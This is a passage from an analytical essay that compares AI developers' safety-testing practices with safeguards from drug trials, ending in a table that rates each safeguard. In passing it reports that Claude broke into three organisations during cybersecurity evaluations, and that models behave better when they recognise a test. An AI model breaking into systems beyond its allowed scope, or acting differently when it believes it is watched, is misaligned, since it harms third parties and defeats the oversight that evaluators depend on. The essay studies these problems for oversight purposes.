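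The timing supports the less charitable reading. The lower threshold disappeared just as models were approaching it, and the July revision took effect a week before the cutoff date for the August report's assessment of the company's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves. The same two people made the final decision on Opus 4.6, so the people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold also propose where to set it.

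Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is a clearer case of a standard becoming more lenient when the company's models may have already crossed it. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make such weapons. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new definition. So they might have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to better match the danger it is worried about, which may be true, but the danger hadn't changed since February.

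Mowshowitz considers the new AI-research wording acceptable but worries that the weapons wording covers only one route to a catastrophe. He now expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they seem wrong, because "that is what commitments are for". He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

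Anthropic at least makes its changes visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. When a company doesn't log its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is adapting its policy or weakening it.

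Drug researchers may also change a registered plan, usually on the condition that they do so before seeing the results. AI companies can hardly ever meet that condition, because their staff are already using the next model when they revise the policy. They could instead apply both the old and the new wording in at least one report. Readers would then see whether the change altered the verdict, and a company that had learned something could explain why the new verdict was better.

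### Letting someone else analyse the data

A drug company seeking US approval normally has to give the FDA data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians can use to repeat the company's analysis. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analysis, but they began a pilot with raw data in 2022.

Re-analysis can change a trial's conclusion without new patients. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) found 37 published re-analyses, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients to treat. Nine of the 13 implied treating more patients, so re-analysis doesn't always count against a treatment. Only five of the 37 had entirely independent authors. The 35% figure is probably too high for trials in general, because a re-analysis that confirms the original is harder to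 publish.

Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, shows why the underlying records matter. The original article in 2001 called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. For *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data, including individual patient records, and found no meaningful benefit and an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The original article had listed some of these events as "emotional lability", which readers could not have discovered from the published totals.

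In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's staff went back through the transcripts of their hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this search turned up Claude's break-ins at three organisations. The evidence was already in the company's files, but nobody found it until a competitor's accident prompted the search, which suggests that a regulator or outside evaluator should be able to demand one. SiliconANGLE reports that the incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

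No regulator routinely re-analyses AI companies' safety tests. The nearest equivalents are voluntary reviews, which vary in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not check the observations behind it. For an earlier review of a pilot report in 2025, METR also received samples of unredacted data from Anthropic's alignment tests and an internal team's draft criticism of the report.

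METR's assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research went further, because Anthropic supplied internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and according to Brinsa, METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. METR could do its own analysis of the data, but almost nobody else can re-analyse METR's work because of the redactions.

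Anthropic's policy now lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, demand an outside review of any risk report. The trust had not demanded one for the August report. A review would start from the company's report, and reviewers would be asked to comment publicly within 30 days. This is closer to the traditional European approach to drug review than to the FDA's.

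A re-analysis wouldn't have to cover every transcript. If 1% of a company's transcripts contain a problem that its graders missed, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a problem in one of every 10,000 transcripts, the same chance would require a sample of about 30,000, which is too many for people to read. The reviewers would then need AI graders too, and should choose ones that the company didn't make.

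The main difference from medicine is speed. A drug doesn't change during a year of review, but a company can replace a model in the 11 weeks that METR's assessment took. Re-analysis will therefore often come too late to affect the decision to release a model. It can still show whether a company's past conclusions followed from its data, and staff may count more carefully if they expect someone to check their counts.

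### The safeguards compared

The table covers the safeguards discussed so far. The third column has a rating of the evidence, from any field, that each safeguard reduces bias or reveals what testers miss. The last column has a judgment of how well it would work for an AI product that changes every week.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Fit with weekly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
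| Grading transcripts without the model's name | Leniency towards the company's own model | Fairly strong where two assessors judged the same patients; weak between trials | Good |
| Unlabelled versions in daily use | Loyalty and expectations | Indirect, from the same medical trials | Good for similar versions, poor for big advances |
| A grader from another developer | A model's preference for its own work | Good for the existence of the bias; little on safety tests | Good, if someone rechecks each new grader |
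| Tests built from real work | Models behaving better when they recognise a test | Limited | Fair, because tests go out of date |
| Planted flaws | Unknown sensitivity | Good in medicine; few AI exercises | Good for transcripts, slower for whole models |
| Comparing separate lists of flaws from staff and outsiders | Unknown sensitivity | Established in ecology; untried here | Poor, because both groups need the same frozen version |
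| Registered test plans | Choosing outcomes after seeing results | Suggestive, with rival explanations | Good for formal tests, fair for red-teaming |
| Old and new thresholds applied side by side | Moving the goal | Untested | Good |
| Re-analysis of raw data | Errors and selective reporting | Moderate, from selected cases | Poor for release decisions, good for checking past ones |
| Neutral survey questions, with follow-up of all kinds of answer | Steering staff towards the reassuring answer | One detailed case | Good |
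| An internal team that argues against release | Shared optimism | Indirect, from experts assigned to a side | Good |
| Two companies' teams testing both models | Loyalty, as distinct from lack of skill | One informal exchange | Fair |
| The same private tests for every developer | Choosing flattering tests | Untested as a cure for bias | Good, while the questions stay secret |
| Bug bounties and public flaw reports | Too few testers with too little variety | Good for finding flaws | Good |
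| Embedded outside testers | Internal problems that outsiders can't see | One promising pilot | Good, if access is continuous |
| An independent committee that sees results first | Managers explaining away bad news | Long use in medicine, but mostly individual cases | Fair, if it can meet at short notice |
| Outside testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, with random re-checks | Pleasing the client | Strong, from a randomised experiment on pollution audits | Fair, because few organisations can do the work |
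| Disclosure of financial interests | Hidden conflicts | Mixed; it can make advice worse | Good, but weak on its own |
| Bans and cooling-off periods for conflicts | Hopes of a job or profit | Little direct evidence | Good |
| Legal protection for staff who report problems | Fear of punishment | Unmeasured for AI testers | Good |
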